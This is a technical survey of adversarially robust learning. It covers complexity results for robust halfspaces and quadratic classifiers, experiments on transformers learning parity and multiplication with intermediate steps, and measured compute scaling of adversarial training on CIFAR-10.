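Suppose an adversary may shift every coordinate by up to γ. Shifting coordinate i by γ changes the sum by γ|w_i|, and the adversary can choose the harmful direction each time. The halfspace therefore gives the right label y (+1 or −1) on every perturbed version of x exactly when

y (w·x) > γ (|w₁| + … + |w_d|).

If the adversary may instead move the input by a total Euclidean distance of γ, the worst move is straight towards the dividing plane. The same condition then holds with the ordinary length of w, √(w₁² + … + w_d²), in place of the sum of absolute values. In general, every way of measuring perturbations has a dual norm ‖w‖*, the largest value that w·z can take for a perturbation z of size 1. The condition becomes

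y (w·x) / ‖w‖* > γ.

The left side is called the margin. Infinitely many possible perturbations thus reduce to one inequality per example.

For instance, let x = (2, 1) have the label +1, and let w = (3, 4), so that w·x = 10. The length of w is 5, so the halfspace still classifies x correctly after any move shorter than 2. The absolute values of the weights add up to 7, so the classification also stays correct if each coordinate shifts by less than 10/7, or about 1.43. Shifting both coordinates down by 1.5 turns x into (0.5, −0.5), where w·x is −0.5 and the classification is wrong. The halfspace with weights (1, 0) uses only the first coordinate and has a margin of 2 under both measures. The two halfspaces are equally robust to Euclidean moves at this point, but the second is more robust to shifts of every coordinate. This difference can be large in high dimensions. For a halfspace with weights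 of equal size on 3,072 coordinates, the sum of absolute values is about 55 times the length.

### Clean labels

If some halfspace makes no robust errors at all, finding one is fast for most perturbation sets that researchers use. The suitable weight vectors form a convex set: if two of them give the right answer on every perturbed example, so does every mixture of the two. Montasser, Goel and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise*, search this set with the ellipsoid method, a standard algorithm from convex optimisation:

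1. Start with an ellipsoid that contains suitable weight vectors, and let w be its centre.
2. For each training example, look for an allowed perturbation that w misclassifies. If there is none for any example, stop and output w.
3. Otherwise, let z be the misclassified point and y its correct label. Every suitable vector v satisfies y(v·z) > 0 and w doesn't, so at least half of the ellipsoid can be discarded.
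4. Enclose the rest in a smaller ellipsoid and repeat.

The number of rounds grows as d² times the number of bits needed to write down the weights and data. Adversarial training also alternates between attack and correction, but for halfspaces both steps are exact.

How step 2 works depends on the perturbation set. The margin formula gives the worst perturbation directly for shifts of bounded size. For other sets, Montasser and colleagues require an efficient separation oracle, a procedure that takes an input x and a point z and either confirms that z is an allowed version of x or returns a plane with z on one side and all the allowed versions on the other. The set need not be convex, because a halfspace that classifies several points correctly also classifies every mixture of them correctly. The method could therefore handle rotations and translations of images if it had an oracle for mixtures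 of the rotated and shifted images.

Montasser and colleagues also proved a converse, that anyone who can efficiently compute whether a halfspace is robust at a given example can build an approximate separation oracle. Without such an oracle, even measuring robust error is infeasible. Suppose an input has one coordinate for every pair of 1,000 cities, and the adversary may pick any round trip that visits every city once and add 1 to the coordinate of each pair along it. For an input labelled +1, the worst perturbation is the shortest round trip, with the halfspace's weights as distances. Finding it is the travelling salesman problem, which is NP-hard.

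### Random label noise

If a random process flips each label with probability η < 1/2, no halfspace will fit all the training labels, so the ellipsoid method no longer works. The usual remedy is to minimise a convex penalty such as the hinge loss, which is 0 when the margin is at least γ and increases linearly as the margin falls below γ.

Flipped labels distort this penalty. Suppose η is 20% and a point lies 5γ from the plane on the correct side. Its hinge loss is 0 with the correct label and 6 with the flipped one, which averages to 1.2. If the plane passed through the point, the loss would be 1 with either label. Minimising the average loss can therefore favour the less robust classifier.

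Montasser and colleagues correct this with a tilted penalty. For a margin s, it is

(1 − λ)(1 − s/γ) if s ≤ γ, and λ(1 − s/γ) if s > γ,

where λ is slightly larger than η. A correctly labelled point beyond the margin now has a negative penalty, which offsets the penalty the point would have with a flipped label. With λ = η = 20%, the average penalty is 0.32 at every distance of γ or more on the correct side. It is 0.8 on the plane and 3.68 at a distance of 5γ on the wrong side.

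The tilted penalty is still convex, so mirror descent, a variant of gradient descent, can minimise it in polynomial time. The resulting halfspace has a robust error of at most η + ε, where η accounts for the flipped labels that no classifier can predict. The running time grows as η approaches one half. The halfspace is only guaranteed to withstand perturbations of size γ/2, although Montasser and colleagues note that a stronger version of the argument extends the guarantee to γ times any constant below 1.

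### Arbitrary label errors

Real labelling errors are often systematic, as when a labeller calls every dog of one breed a cat. If the errors can follow any pattern, learning halfspaces is hard even without an adversary. Earlier results that Montasser and colleagues cite show that even doing slightly better than guessing is intractable.

The problem is easier when a robust halfspace exists, because that halfspace classifies most examples with a margin. In *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise*, Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi (2020) scale all inputs to size at most 1 and compare the learner with the halfspace that has the lowest robust error at radius γ. The learner may make, say, 10% more robust errors than that halfspace, and it need only withstand perturbations of size 0.9γ.

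Their algorithm builds on an online learner, which receives examples one at a time and updates its weights after each mistake. If some halfspace classifies all the examples with margin γ, the online learner makes at most M mistakes, where M grows as 1/γ². The difficulty is to feed it only examples that the best halfspace gets right. In outline, the algorithm guesses them:

1. Run the online learner on a list of examples, which is empty at first, and find all the training examples on which the resulting halfspace fails.
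2. If it fails on at least 10% more examples than the best halfspace does, then at least one in eleven of its failures is an example that the best halfspace gets right. Add a random failure to the list.
3. Repeat up to M times. If every guess was lucky, the online learner has no mistakes left to make, so one of the halfspaces along the way must have been good enough.
4. Start again many times and keep the best halfspace.

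The chance that all the guesses are lucky shrinks exponentially with M. Ignoring constants in the exponents, the running time is about 2^(1/γ²) times a polynomial for Euclidean perturbations and about d^(1/γ²) for shifts of every coordinate. With γ = 0.1 and d = 1,000, these are about 10^30 and 10^300, though both count as polynomial for a fixed γ. The number of examples needed grows only as 1/γ² in the Euclidean case and as (log d)/γ² in the other.

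This much computation is necessary if the learner must be proper and withstand perturbations of the full radius. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that for shifts of 0.5 per coordinate, no polynomial-time proper learner comes within any constant factor of the best robust error, unless efficient randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP.

Their proof starts from noisy data that are hard for ordinary proper learning. It appends to each input a coordinate that equals the label, and adds many copies of the point (1, …, 1, 0) with the label +1. If a halfspace's weights are scaled so that their absolute values add up to 1, it can classify the added copies robustly only if it puts at most half of its weight on the label coordinate. That coordinate then contributes at most 0.5 to the margin, and the adversary's shifts remove exactly 0.5, so the remaining weights have to classify the original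 data, which is the hard problem. Without an adversary, a halfspace that relies almost entirely on the label coordinate makes no errors.

The cryptographic tasks also used a coordinate that reveals the label. Here the class is natural, and the result assumes only worst-case hardness. But slightly weaker requirements remove the gap, because the guessing algorithm runs in polynomial time if the learner only has to withstand shifts of 0.45 and may make 10% more errors than the best halfspace.

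In a second hardness result, Diakonikolas and colleagues concluded that proper learners allowed a small reduction in radius cannot do much better than d^(1/γ²) when the adversary shifts every coordinate. They assumed a strengthened form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which it takes exponential time even to tell formulas that have a solution from formulas that are far from having one. Refuting the original hypothesis also refuted the stronger one. *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin* (2019), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, gave a similar lower bound for Euclidean perturbations, which lost its support in the same way.

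The reduction behind the second result is still valid. It starts from Label Cover, the problem of choosing values for k variables so that many constraints hold. A halfspace encodes a choice by giving each chosen value a weight of 1/k. The training points add up these weights with random signs. When the choices satisfy the constraints, weights merge before the signs are applied. With random signs, a hundred separate weights of 0.01 typically add up to about 0.1, but 25 merged weights of 0.04 add up to about 0.2, so a solution has roughly twice the margin. A much faster robust learner would still give a much faster algorithm for Label Cover, but the hypothesis that ruled out such an algorithm is false. Both papers left open whether improper learners could be much faster.

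### Quadratic classifiers

A quadratic classifier outputs the sign of a polynomial that may contain squares and products of two coordinates. It is easy to learn with clean labels and no adversary, because it is a halfspace over a longer list of features. A hundred coordinates give 5,150 features, and linear programming finds weights that fit the data.

An adversary who can shift each coordinate makes the problem much harder, because finding the worst perturbation now means maximising a quadratic polynomial over a cube. A special case is dividing people into two teams so that as many pairs of rivals as possible are on opposite teams. If x_i is +1 or −1 depending on person i's team, the best division maximises the sum of −x_i x_j over all pairs of rivals. Finding that division is NP-hard. In the terms of Montasser and colleagues, the perturbed features have no efficient separation oracle unless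 P equals NP.

Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan (2019), in *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization*, solve an easier version of the maximisation. They replace each number x_i by a vector and each product by an inner product, which gives a semidefinite program that a computer can solve efficiently. Random rounding then turns the vectors back into numbers. The resulting perturbation is at least as harmful as the worst one of size δ, but it may be larger than δ by a factor of order √(log n), where n is the number of coordinates. If a perfect robust quadratic classifier exists for radius δ, a learner that uses this search in step 2 of the ellipsoid method can find one that is robust for a radius smaller by the same factor. For images with 3,072 numbers, √(ln n) is about 2.8, and the full factor is this times a constant.

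Some loss of radius is unavoidable for an efficient proper learner. Proving this takes more than showing that a given classifier is hard to check, because the learner could output a different one. With a single training example, for instance, a classifier that always gives the same answer is perfectly robust. Awasthi and colleagues therefore constructed about n² labelled points that nearly fix the coefficients of any quadratic classifier that fits them, so that whether a robust one exists depends on the answer to a hard maximisation problem. They concluded that reaching a low robust error remains hard even when the radius is reduced by a factor of some small power of log n.

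At the full radius, an efficient learner can't even find a quadratic classifier whose robust error is some constant below 1/4, although one with no robust errors exists. This theorem assumes only that NP differs from RP, the class of problems that efficient randomised algorithms can solve with one-sided error. It gives the clearest computational gap in a natural class, since the labels are clean and ordinary learning is easy. But it doesn't cover learners that output other kinds of classifier, and it relies on worst-case data.

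### Log-concave data

Arbitrary label errors can be easier to handle when the data is well-behaved. Lange and Vasilyan (2025), in *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals*, study distributions whose density has a concave logarithm, such as the Gaussian. They scale the data to variance 1 in every direction and require extreme values to be about as rare as under a Gaussian. Every halfspace is then robust at most points, because few points lie close to its boundary. For a Gaussian, at most about 4% of points lie within 0.05 of any given plane.

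However, the fastest known methods for learning from such data with arbitrary label errors fit a polynomial of degree about 1/ε² and classify by its sign, rather than outputting a halfspace. A small change to the input can flip this classifier's answer. For example, the sign of the product of 100 Gaussian coordinates flips when any one of them crosses zero, and with probability about 55%, at least one is within 0.01 of zero.

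Lange and Vasilyan's algorithm repairs this in three steps:

1. **Constrained regression.** Fit a polynomial to the labels, subject to limits on how often small random perturbations change its output and on how many points disagree with most of their neighbourhood.
2. **Partition and rounding.** Convert the polynomial's values into labels using a threshold. A random threshold gives low error, low sensitivity to noise and few isolated points on average, but perhaps no single threshold gives all three at once. A suitable mixture of four thresholds does. The algorithm divides the space into four slabs along a random direction and uses a different threshold in each.
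3. **Local correction.** To classify a point, sample random points near it and reverse the label if too many of them have the other one. This turns robustness to random perturbations into robustness to adversarial ones.

The final classifier's ordinary error exceeds that of the best halfspace by at most a constant times ε. The share of points within distance r of a point with a different label is at most a constant times r + ε.

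The algorithm takes about d^(1/ε²) examples and as many steps, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. At ε = 0.1 the exponent is about 100, so even ten-dimensional data would require some 10^100 examples. The algorithm is polynomial in d for a fixed ε, but impractical for small ε. The general sample bounds show that far fewer examples provide enough information, about d/ε², or 1,000 in this case, up to a constant.

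Requiring robustness adds little to this running time. The best algorithm for ordinary learning takes about as long, and Lange and Vasilyan note that a lower bound for statistical query algorithms nearly matches it. Accepting slightly more errors saves much more time than dropping the robustness requirement. For Gaussian data and halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin, they cite a polynomial-time algorithm whose error is at most (1 + α) times the best possible, plus ε, for any fixed α > 0. If the best halfspace is wrong on 10% of examples, α = 0.1 allows an error of 11%, plus ε. The algorithm outputs a halfspace, so the resulting classifier is also robust at most points.

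### What makes robust learning harder

The table compares the main results, omitting constants in the exponents. "Reduced" means the output classifier withstands somewhat smaller perturbations than the classifier it is compared with.

| Target and labels | Perturbations | Output | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfspace, clean labels | Any set with a separation oracle | Halfspace | Polynomial |
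| Halfspace, random flips | Bounded size, reduced | Halfspace | Polynomial |
| Halfspace, arbitrary errors | Euclidean, reduced | Halfspace | 2^(1/γ²) × polynomial |
| Halfspace, arbitrary errors | Every coordinate, reduced | Halfspace | d^(1/γ²) |
| Halfspace, arbitrary errors | Every coordinate, full radius | Halfspace | Not polynomial unless NP is in RP |
| Halfspace, arbitrary errors, log-concave data | Euclidean | Any classifier | d^(1/ε²) |
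| Quadratic, clean labels | Every coordinate, reduced by about √(log n) | Quadratic | Polynomial |
| Quadratic, clean labels | Every coordinate, full radius | Quadratic | Not polynomial unless NP = RP |

The difficulty of training a robust halfspace depends more on the pattern of label errors than on the adversary. If labels are flipped at random, the problem can still be solved in polynomial time, but arbitrary errors make learning hard even without an adversary. The perturbation set matters mainly because it affects how hard it is to find the worst perturbation. A one-line formula gives it for a halfspace, but finding it for a quadratic classifier is NP-hard.

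Under the log-concave assumption, the running time is polynomial in d for a fixed ε, whereas the guessing algorithm, scaled to such data, takes time exponential in a power of d. Allowing the learner to output something other than a linear classifier also helps. For Gaussian data, the best known proper learner that gets within ε of the optimal error takes time d raised to about 1/ε⁴ instead of 1/ε², and for general log-concave data, every known proper learner takes time exponential in d. The two hardness results for the full radius apply only to proper learners, so they don't rule out efficient improper learners.

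## Experiments on functions that networks can represent but fail to learn

A failed training run on real data doesn't show whether a good network exists. For some functions, researchers can first show that one exists by writing down weights that work, then check whether training finds them. The usual test case is parity, and most of the recent experiments use transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models.

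A transformer processes a sequence, such as a string of bits. At each position, an attention layer takes a weighted average of the values at other positions, and a small network then transforms the result. This design can easily compute the parity of a chosen set of bits. The attention layer puts equal weight on the chosen bits and none on the rest, so the average determines how many of them are ones. The small network then maps even counts to one answer and odd counts to the other.

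A network can represent a function if some setting of its weights computes it. It can learn the function only if training on examples reaches such a setting. For parity, the lower bound on statistical queries gives reason to doubt that gradient descent will reach one.

### Training on answers and training on steps

Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, studied the parity of k out of d bits, where the learner does not know which k. They wrote each bit as +1 or −1, which turns parity into multiplication. If k is a power of two, one can multiply the k bits in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, until one product remains. This takes k − 1 multiplications across log₂ k levels.

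Their transformer builds up these results by applying a single attention layer repeatedly. The layer is followed by a small network, fixed in advance, that turns an average of 1 or −1 into 1 and an average of 0 into −1. The output is therefore the product ab when half of the attention is on bit a and half is on bit b. The transformer only has to learn where to put the attention.

Their lower bound covers learners that train on inputs and final answers and see only approximate gradients of the average error. With exponentially many examples, exponentially small errors in the gradients can keep every such learner from doing better than guessing for any polynomial number of updates. With fewer examples the bound is much weaker, because different parities are then correlated by chance and the gradients contain some information. For d¹⁵ examples, it implies only that a network like theirs needs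 more than about d updates. At d = 64 that is about 10²⁷ examples, so the theorem barely constrains training runs of realistic size. It also doesn't cover learners that compare examples with one another, as Gaussian elimination does.

The same transformer can learn from slightly more than d² examples in one gradient update if the training data include the result of every multiplication. This requires teacher forcing, which means that each step receives the correct earlier results as input. If the network has to use its own earlier results, it needs log₂ k updates, which is five for k = 32, and a filter that blanks out later steps until the earlier ones are reliable.

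Kim and Suzuki tested this on 100,000 inputs of 64 bits, with k equal to 8, 16 and 32. For k = 32 there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ possible sets of bits, and linear algebra could find the right one from the first hundred examples. The network trained on final answers failed for all three values of k, and for k = 32 its outputs settled near zero, halfway between the two answers. It could apply its layer k − 1 times, so it did not fail for lack of computing steps.

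With teacher forcing, the network learned all three parities. When it calculated each step from its own earlier outputs instead, it learned the parity of 8 bits but failed on 16 and 32, even with labels for the steps, because early mistakes made every later step wrong. Adding the filter solved this problem.

### A four-bit example

Suppose the inputs have eight bits and the hidden set is bits 2, 3, 5 and 8. The label is y = x₂x₃x₅x₈. The intermediate steps are s = x₂x₃ and t = x₅x₈, and the last step is y = st.

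Before training, the network spreads its attention evenly. It computes

z = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a₈x₈,

where every weight a is 1/8, and its output is roughly −1 + cz² for some positive constant c. Training on s adjusts the weights to increase the average of s × z². Multiplying out z² gives the product of every pair of bits, and s is uncorrelated with all of these products except x₂x₃. What is left is

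E[ s z² ] = 2 a₂ a₃.

The derivative is 2 × 1/8 = 1/4 for a₂ and for a₃, and zero for the other six weights. The part of the gradient that does not involve the labels is the same for all eight weights, so it has no effect, because attention weights must add up to 1. The first update therefore moves attention to the two correct bits.

Training on y directly gives no such hint. It is uncorrelated with every pair of bits, so E[ y z² ] is zero whatever the weights are. A network that had already found bits 2, 3 and 5 would get no credit for it. If the output also contained a term in z⁴, there would be some signal, since

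E[ y z⁴ ] = 24 a₂ a₃ a₅ a₈,

but it fades quickly as inputs get longer. With 64 bits, the derivative is 2/64, or about 0.03, for a pair and 24/64³, or about 0.0001, for four bits. Chance fluctuations over 100,000 examples are around 0.0008, so the pair stands out clearly and the set of four is lost in the noise. For eight hidden bits, the leading term is about 10⁻⁸.

Intermediate supervision replaces one target that is uncorrelated with every simpler function of the inputs with three targets that each depend on a pair of values. With teacher forcing, the correct s and t are part of the input when the network learns y. The input then has ten values, which form 45 pairs, and only the pair s and t has y as its product. The network can therefore learn all three steps from the same batch of examples. Without teacher forcing, it can't learn y until it gets s and t right, so the number of updates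 grows with the number of levels.

*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) had already proved that such labels let recurrent networks, which read their input one element at a time, learn hidden parities in polynomially many updates.

### Steep solutions

Transformers have trouble learning parity even when they don't have to discover which input bits matter. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) considers the parity of all n input bits. There is only one such function, so the argument that a learner must search through many uncorrelated candidates does not apply. Recurrent networks learn it easily. Chiang and Cholak (2022) built a transformer by hand that computes it, but they found that gradient descent did not reach their solution and that a small change to one of its parameters greatly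 increased the error.

Hahn and Rofin proved that every transformer that computes parity is similarly brittle when inputs are long. The relevant property is average sensitivity, the number of single-bit flips that change the answer, averaged over all inputs. For inputs of n bits, it is n for parity, about √n for the majority function, and 1 for a function that copies the first bit. If attention is spread evenly over 100 bits, each coded as +1 or −1, flipping one bit changes their average by only 0.02, but the parity must change between +1 and −1. Some part of the network must therefore magnify the difference about a hundredfold, and it also magnifies small errors in the weights.

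Their theorem concerns what happens to the output when every weight moves slightly in a random direction. However small the movement is, the mean squared change in the output is at least about

(average sensitivity) / n

once the inputs are long enough, apart from a term that is tiny for wide networks. For parity the ratio is 1, which is as bad as replacing every answer by 0. For majority and the first bit it approaches zero.

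In experiments on input lengths from 4 to 30, the steepness around trained solutions increased with length for parity. For three less sensitive functions, it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly increased. These measurements include only successful runs, so training can find parity at these lengths. At length 25, the error dropped suddenly just as the steepness rose. When the network instead updated a running parity one bit at a time, the steepness stayed low even for inputs of about 300 bits, since each step depends on only two values.

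The steepness also affects what networks do with inputs outside their training data. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on some of the 1,024 possible ten-bit inputs to a random function. On average, the learned functions were less sensitive than the original ones.

A steep solution could plausibly make training fail, but the theorem describes the loss landscape around solutions, not the path training takes. It is also asymptotic and covers transformers that read the whole input at once, whereas most language models read from left to right.

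Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, studied the same contrast by showing that flat solutions generalise. They constructed a transformer for functions built from small parities and bounded its steepness and the size of its weights. They then assumed a learner that fits the training data perfectly with a solution that is no steeper than this transformer and has no larger weights. For parity of length T, their bound on the learner's error grows in proportion to T with intermediate steps and exponentially with T without them.

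Both of these are upper bounds, so the worse one does not prove that learning without steps must fail. The exponential growth also cannot come from a lack of information in the data, because linear algebra needs so few examples. The bounds assume that the idealised learner fits the data, so they leave out the computation needed to find the solution. In their own experiments, which do include this computation, Lintilhac and Shaikh could not get their networks to converge on functions built from parities of more than five bits, and parities of five bits took many times longer than parities of fewer bits.

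### Removing the steps after training

Intermediate steps also let a network do more computation before it answers, which might explain why they help. Two papers from 2026 separate this effect from the steps' other effects by removing the steps during training.

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, started with the full tree of products and blanked out one level at a time. After four stages, a four-layer transformer computed the parity of a hidden set of 16 out of 30 bits in a single pass, with 100% accuracy. Each layer had taken over one level of the tree. They also proved that the method works in general with polynomially many examples. The proof applies to a network whose design specifies which layer handles which level, but not which bits are in the hidden set.

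Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, proved a similar result for a one-layer transformer and also tried an ordinary two-layer network on a harder problem. Each input had 25 bits, the correct label depended on 12 of them, and a tenth of the labels were wrong. This is a small instance of learning parity with noise, the problem behind some of the cryptographic tasks. Direct training failed, but training succeeded when the inputs at first included hints, which were the parities of the first bit, the first two bits and so on. The hints were gradually set to zero during training, and the final network didn't need them.

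A computer could test all five million sets of 12 bits, so the problem in this experiment is far smaller than a cryptographic one. But the experiment shows that the hard part was finding the weights, since the same network could represent the solution and compute it without help.

### Multiplication and counting

Multiplying two four-digit numbers is a more familiar task that transformers can represent but often fail to learn. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer on about 80,000 problems with their answers. It got about 81% of the digits right but fewer than 1% of the complete products, and a twelve-layer version did no better. The middle digits were the hardest to learn because they depend on the most partial products and carries. The two-layer network reached 100% accuracy when the training data included the written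 calculation at first and then gradually shortened it. It reached 99% without any written steps when an extra training objective made it predict the running sum behind each digit.

These results look like those for parity, but a later experiment suggests a different explanation. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) put a space between neighbouring digits and left the data otherwise unchanged. Networks trained on answers alone then got 89% of products right in the best of three runs and 78% in the worst, compared with 1% without the spaces. They suspect the spaces help because each one gives the network a separate place to work out the next digit. They ran the version without spaces only once, though Bai and colleagues had found the same failure in a different setup.

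A change of formatting can therefore make a training failure disappear, so failure under the usual recipe is weak evidence that a task is computationally hard. The evidence is stronger for hidden parities because lower bounds also show that they are hard to learn, at least for learners that rely on averages.

Tsilivis and colleagues also tested counting, where a transformer reads up to 25 numbers and has to give their sum modulo n. The transformer failed to learn the task from final sums but succeeded when trained on all the intermediate sums. Gradually removing the intermediate sums from training often produced a network that gave the right answer without writing out the steps. But many of these networks did worse when the test inputs came from a different distribution, and the decline grew as more steps were removed. The accuracy of networks that still wrote out their steps hardly fell.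 This would be a serious drawback for a safety property, because the network would appear to have learned the rule until the inputs changed.

### Gaps and training signals

The computational gap in these experiments depends on the training signal as well as the task. A richer signal can make an infeasible search easy, even with the same inputs, target function and network.

Intermediate steps give the learner more information, but a theorem in *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) limits how much they can reduce the number of examples needed. Suppose n worked examples, each with M yes-or-no steps, are enough to learn a task to an error of ε/24. Then roughly n × 40M/ε examples that show only the outcome are enough for an error of ε. With ten steps and ε = 0.1, that is 4,000 times as many examples, a large factor but one that grows only polynomially in M and 1/ε. However, the learner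 in the proof tries every way of filling in the missing steps, and for 20 examples with ten steps each there are 2²⁰⁰ ways. Any benefit of the steps beyond the polynomial factor is therefore a saving in computation rather than data.

Given standard assumptions, some tasks are provably too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn from final answers alone, even when each single step is easy to learn. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) cites a result of this kind by Joshi and colleagues for linear classifiers that repeatedly read their own outputs.

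*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) points out that every efficiently computable yes-or-no function becomes efficiently learnable if the examples show enough of the computation. In principle, this includes the pseudorandom functions behind the cryptographic tasks. Someone with the key could attach the intermediate results to every example, so the learner would no longer have to break a cipher. The hardness proofs still hold, because they assume the learner sees only inputs and labels.

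### Supplying the steps

Someone has to provide correct versions of those intermediate steps. Writing down the intermediate products of a hidden parity requires knowing which bits are in the hidden set, which is the whole answer. The parity experiments therefore show that a teacher who already has the solution can train a network to learn it by gradient descent. Multiplication is a better case because people know a procedure that produces correct steps for any new problem.

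Training can succeed even when only some examples include the intermediate steps. In their 2025 experiments, Tsilivis and colleagues trained transformers on the parity of 50 bits, and only a quarter of the training sequences showed the running products. After about ten million sequences, the network's most likely response was a short guess that was right half the time, but it had learned to write a long, correct solution in about a quarter of its responses. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer then raised the accuracy to 100% within a few updates.

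This was so fast because keeping only the correct responses doubles the odds of a long one, as long responses are always right and short ones are right half the time. The odds start at 1 to 3 and become 2 to 3 after one round and 4 to 3 after two. Reinforcement learning strengthens good steps that the network already produces, so it fails if these are too rare. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) describes a chain of small parities on which it fails for this reason. Revealing part of a correct solution makes the task learnable, but this again requires someone to have the solution.

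For many safety properties, nobody can write such solutions. People can recognise a cat in a distorted photograph but can't list the calculations that lead from the pixels to the label. For honest reporting, the right intermediate steps would describe the information the model has, which its trainers often can't check.

Parity is also a poor model of robustness, because it is maximally sensitive and a robust classifier must be insensitive. If an adversary may flip one bit and the robust error on random inputs is 1%, then single flips change the classifier's output on at most 1% of inputs, so its average sensitivity is at most 0.01n. At that sensitivity, the lower bound on steepness from Hahn and Rofin's theorem is close to zero, so the theorem gives no reason to expect that robust classifiers are hard for transformers to learn.

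## The measured cost of robustness in image classifiers

Researchers have measured how much computation robust image classification takes with existing methods, but nobody has proved that it is hard to learn. Robust accuracy on small photographs has risen by about 30 percentage points since 2018. Roughly half of that rise came from training on artificially generated images. Each further point now takes a very large amount of computation.

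### One step of adversarial training

Adversarial training looks for the network weights θ that minimise

E[ max L(f(x + δ), y) ],

where f is the network with weights θ, L measures how far its output is from the correct label y, the maximum is over all allowed perturbations δ, and E is the average over images x. Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used a typical recipe:

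1. Take a batch of training images and change their pixels slightly at random.
2. Calculate how the loss depends on each pixel, and move every pixel a small fixed amount in the direction that increases the loss. Trim any change that exceeds the limit.
3. Repeat the second step until it has run ten times.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed images.

If running the network once on an image takes one unit of computation, an ordinary training step takes about three units, one for the output and two for working out how to change the weights. In adversarial training, each of the ten search rounds takes two units, or 20 in total. Running the original image takes one more, and the weight update takes six because it uses both the original and the perturbed image. The total is 27 units, nine times as much as an ordinary step.

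This factor of nine is the same for small and large networks. A much larger increase in computation comes from the size of the networks and the number of images that robust training turns out to need.

### What raised the scores on CIFAR-10

The standard test uses CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes such as "cat" and "truck". An adversary may usually change each pixel value by up to 8/255, or about 3% of the range from darkest to brightest. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests each network with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, and reports its robust accuracy, the share of test images it still labels correctly. The true robust accuracy may be lower, since another attack might succeed where these four fail. A network trained in the ordinary way correctly labels 95% of unperturbed images and 0% under attack.

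The table shows some of the main steps on the leaderboard. All the networks are WideResNets, a common design for image recognition, and the two numbers give their depth and width.

| Year | Network | Generated training images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 34-10 | None | 44.0% |
| 2019 | 34-10 | None | 53.1% |
| 2020 | 70-16 | None | 57.1% |
| 2021 | 70-16 | 1 million | 64.2% |
| 2021 | 70-16 | 100 million | 66.1% |
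| 2023 | 70-16 | 50 million, from a better generator | 70.7% |
| 2024 | 94-16 | 300 million | 73.7% |

The gain in 2019 came from a new loss function, TRADES, which penalises wrong answers on the original image and, separately, any change in the output when the image is perturbed. Between 2020 and 2023 the score rose by 13.6 points with the same network, mostly because of the generated images. Using 50 million images from the newer generator gave a higher score than using 100 million from the older one, so image quality mattered more than quantity.

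The generators behind the 2021 and 2023 results had learned from the CIFAR-10 training images, and RobustBench lists the networks as using no extra data. Generated images can't contain more information about cats and trucks than those 50,000 images and the design of the generator provided. So the 2020 networks fell short partly because they failed to extract information that was already available, and training on generated images recovered some of it. Extra examples saved computation in the same way in the learning problem built from logical formulas.

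Wu, Song and colleagues separated some of these effects in their 2025 paper, *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. They trained a transformer on different mixtures of real and generated images. Its accuracy against a somewhat weaker attack than AutoAttack was 57% with real images only and 74% when nine in ten were generated. Changing the architecture made much less difference. With 50 million generated images and the same length of training, the transformer scored 71.3% against AutoAttack and the 70-16 WideResNet scored 70.7%, although the transformer had a third as many weights. A larger transformer trained for five times as long reached 75.0%.

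That is the highest figure for adversarial training on this test among the results discussed here, but it is not on the RobustBench leaderboard. In April 2026, RobustBench still ranked the 2024 network of Bartoldson and colleagues first, with 73.7%, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also ranked it first in June. A modified version of that network scored 75.3% against AutoAttack, but 73.1% against a stronger attack.

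Robustness also reduces accuracy on unperturbed images. Bunzel (2026) calculated in *VanillaBench* that the ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks label 93.7% of these images correctly on average, while the best ordinary classifier gets 99.5%. The transformer does slightly better than the robust average, at 95.8%.

### Two extrapolations

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, asked how much further computing power could take this progress. Robust accuracy had by then risen from 44% to 71% in about six years. They trained 320 networks and fitted a curve to the best result at each level of compute:

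robust accuracy = C × compute^0.01.

With an exponent this small, ten times the compute multiplies robust accuracy by only 1.023, which raises 60% to about 61.4%. They concluded that extra compute helps adversarial training far less than it helps standard training.

Their best network reached only 60%, so even in 2023 the curve did not describe the strongest methods. They used at most a million generated images. They also tried to reproduce a published result of 63.6% using apparently the same recipe and got 59.9%, which suggests that details of the training setup can matter as much as a large increase in compute.

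Bartoldson and colleagues made 238 training runs a year later and included the quality of the data in their formula. For a network with N weights that trains on D images, the loss under attack is

L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E.

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second as the number of images grows. E is the loss that would remain even with an unlimited network and unlimited data. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures the quality of the generated images, and is 0 if they match real ones statistically. Both B and E increase with the FID, so poor images limit robustness however many there are.

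The formula implied that N and D should grow at about the same rate, and that the previous record holder was too large for the compute used to train it. Using the formula, Bartoldson and colleagues matched that record with 20% less compute. With the same compute, a network less than a third as large scored about one point higher. Their own record, 73.7% on images of 32 by 32 pixels, took more than 10^21 arithmetic operations.

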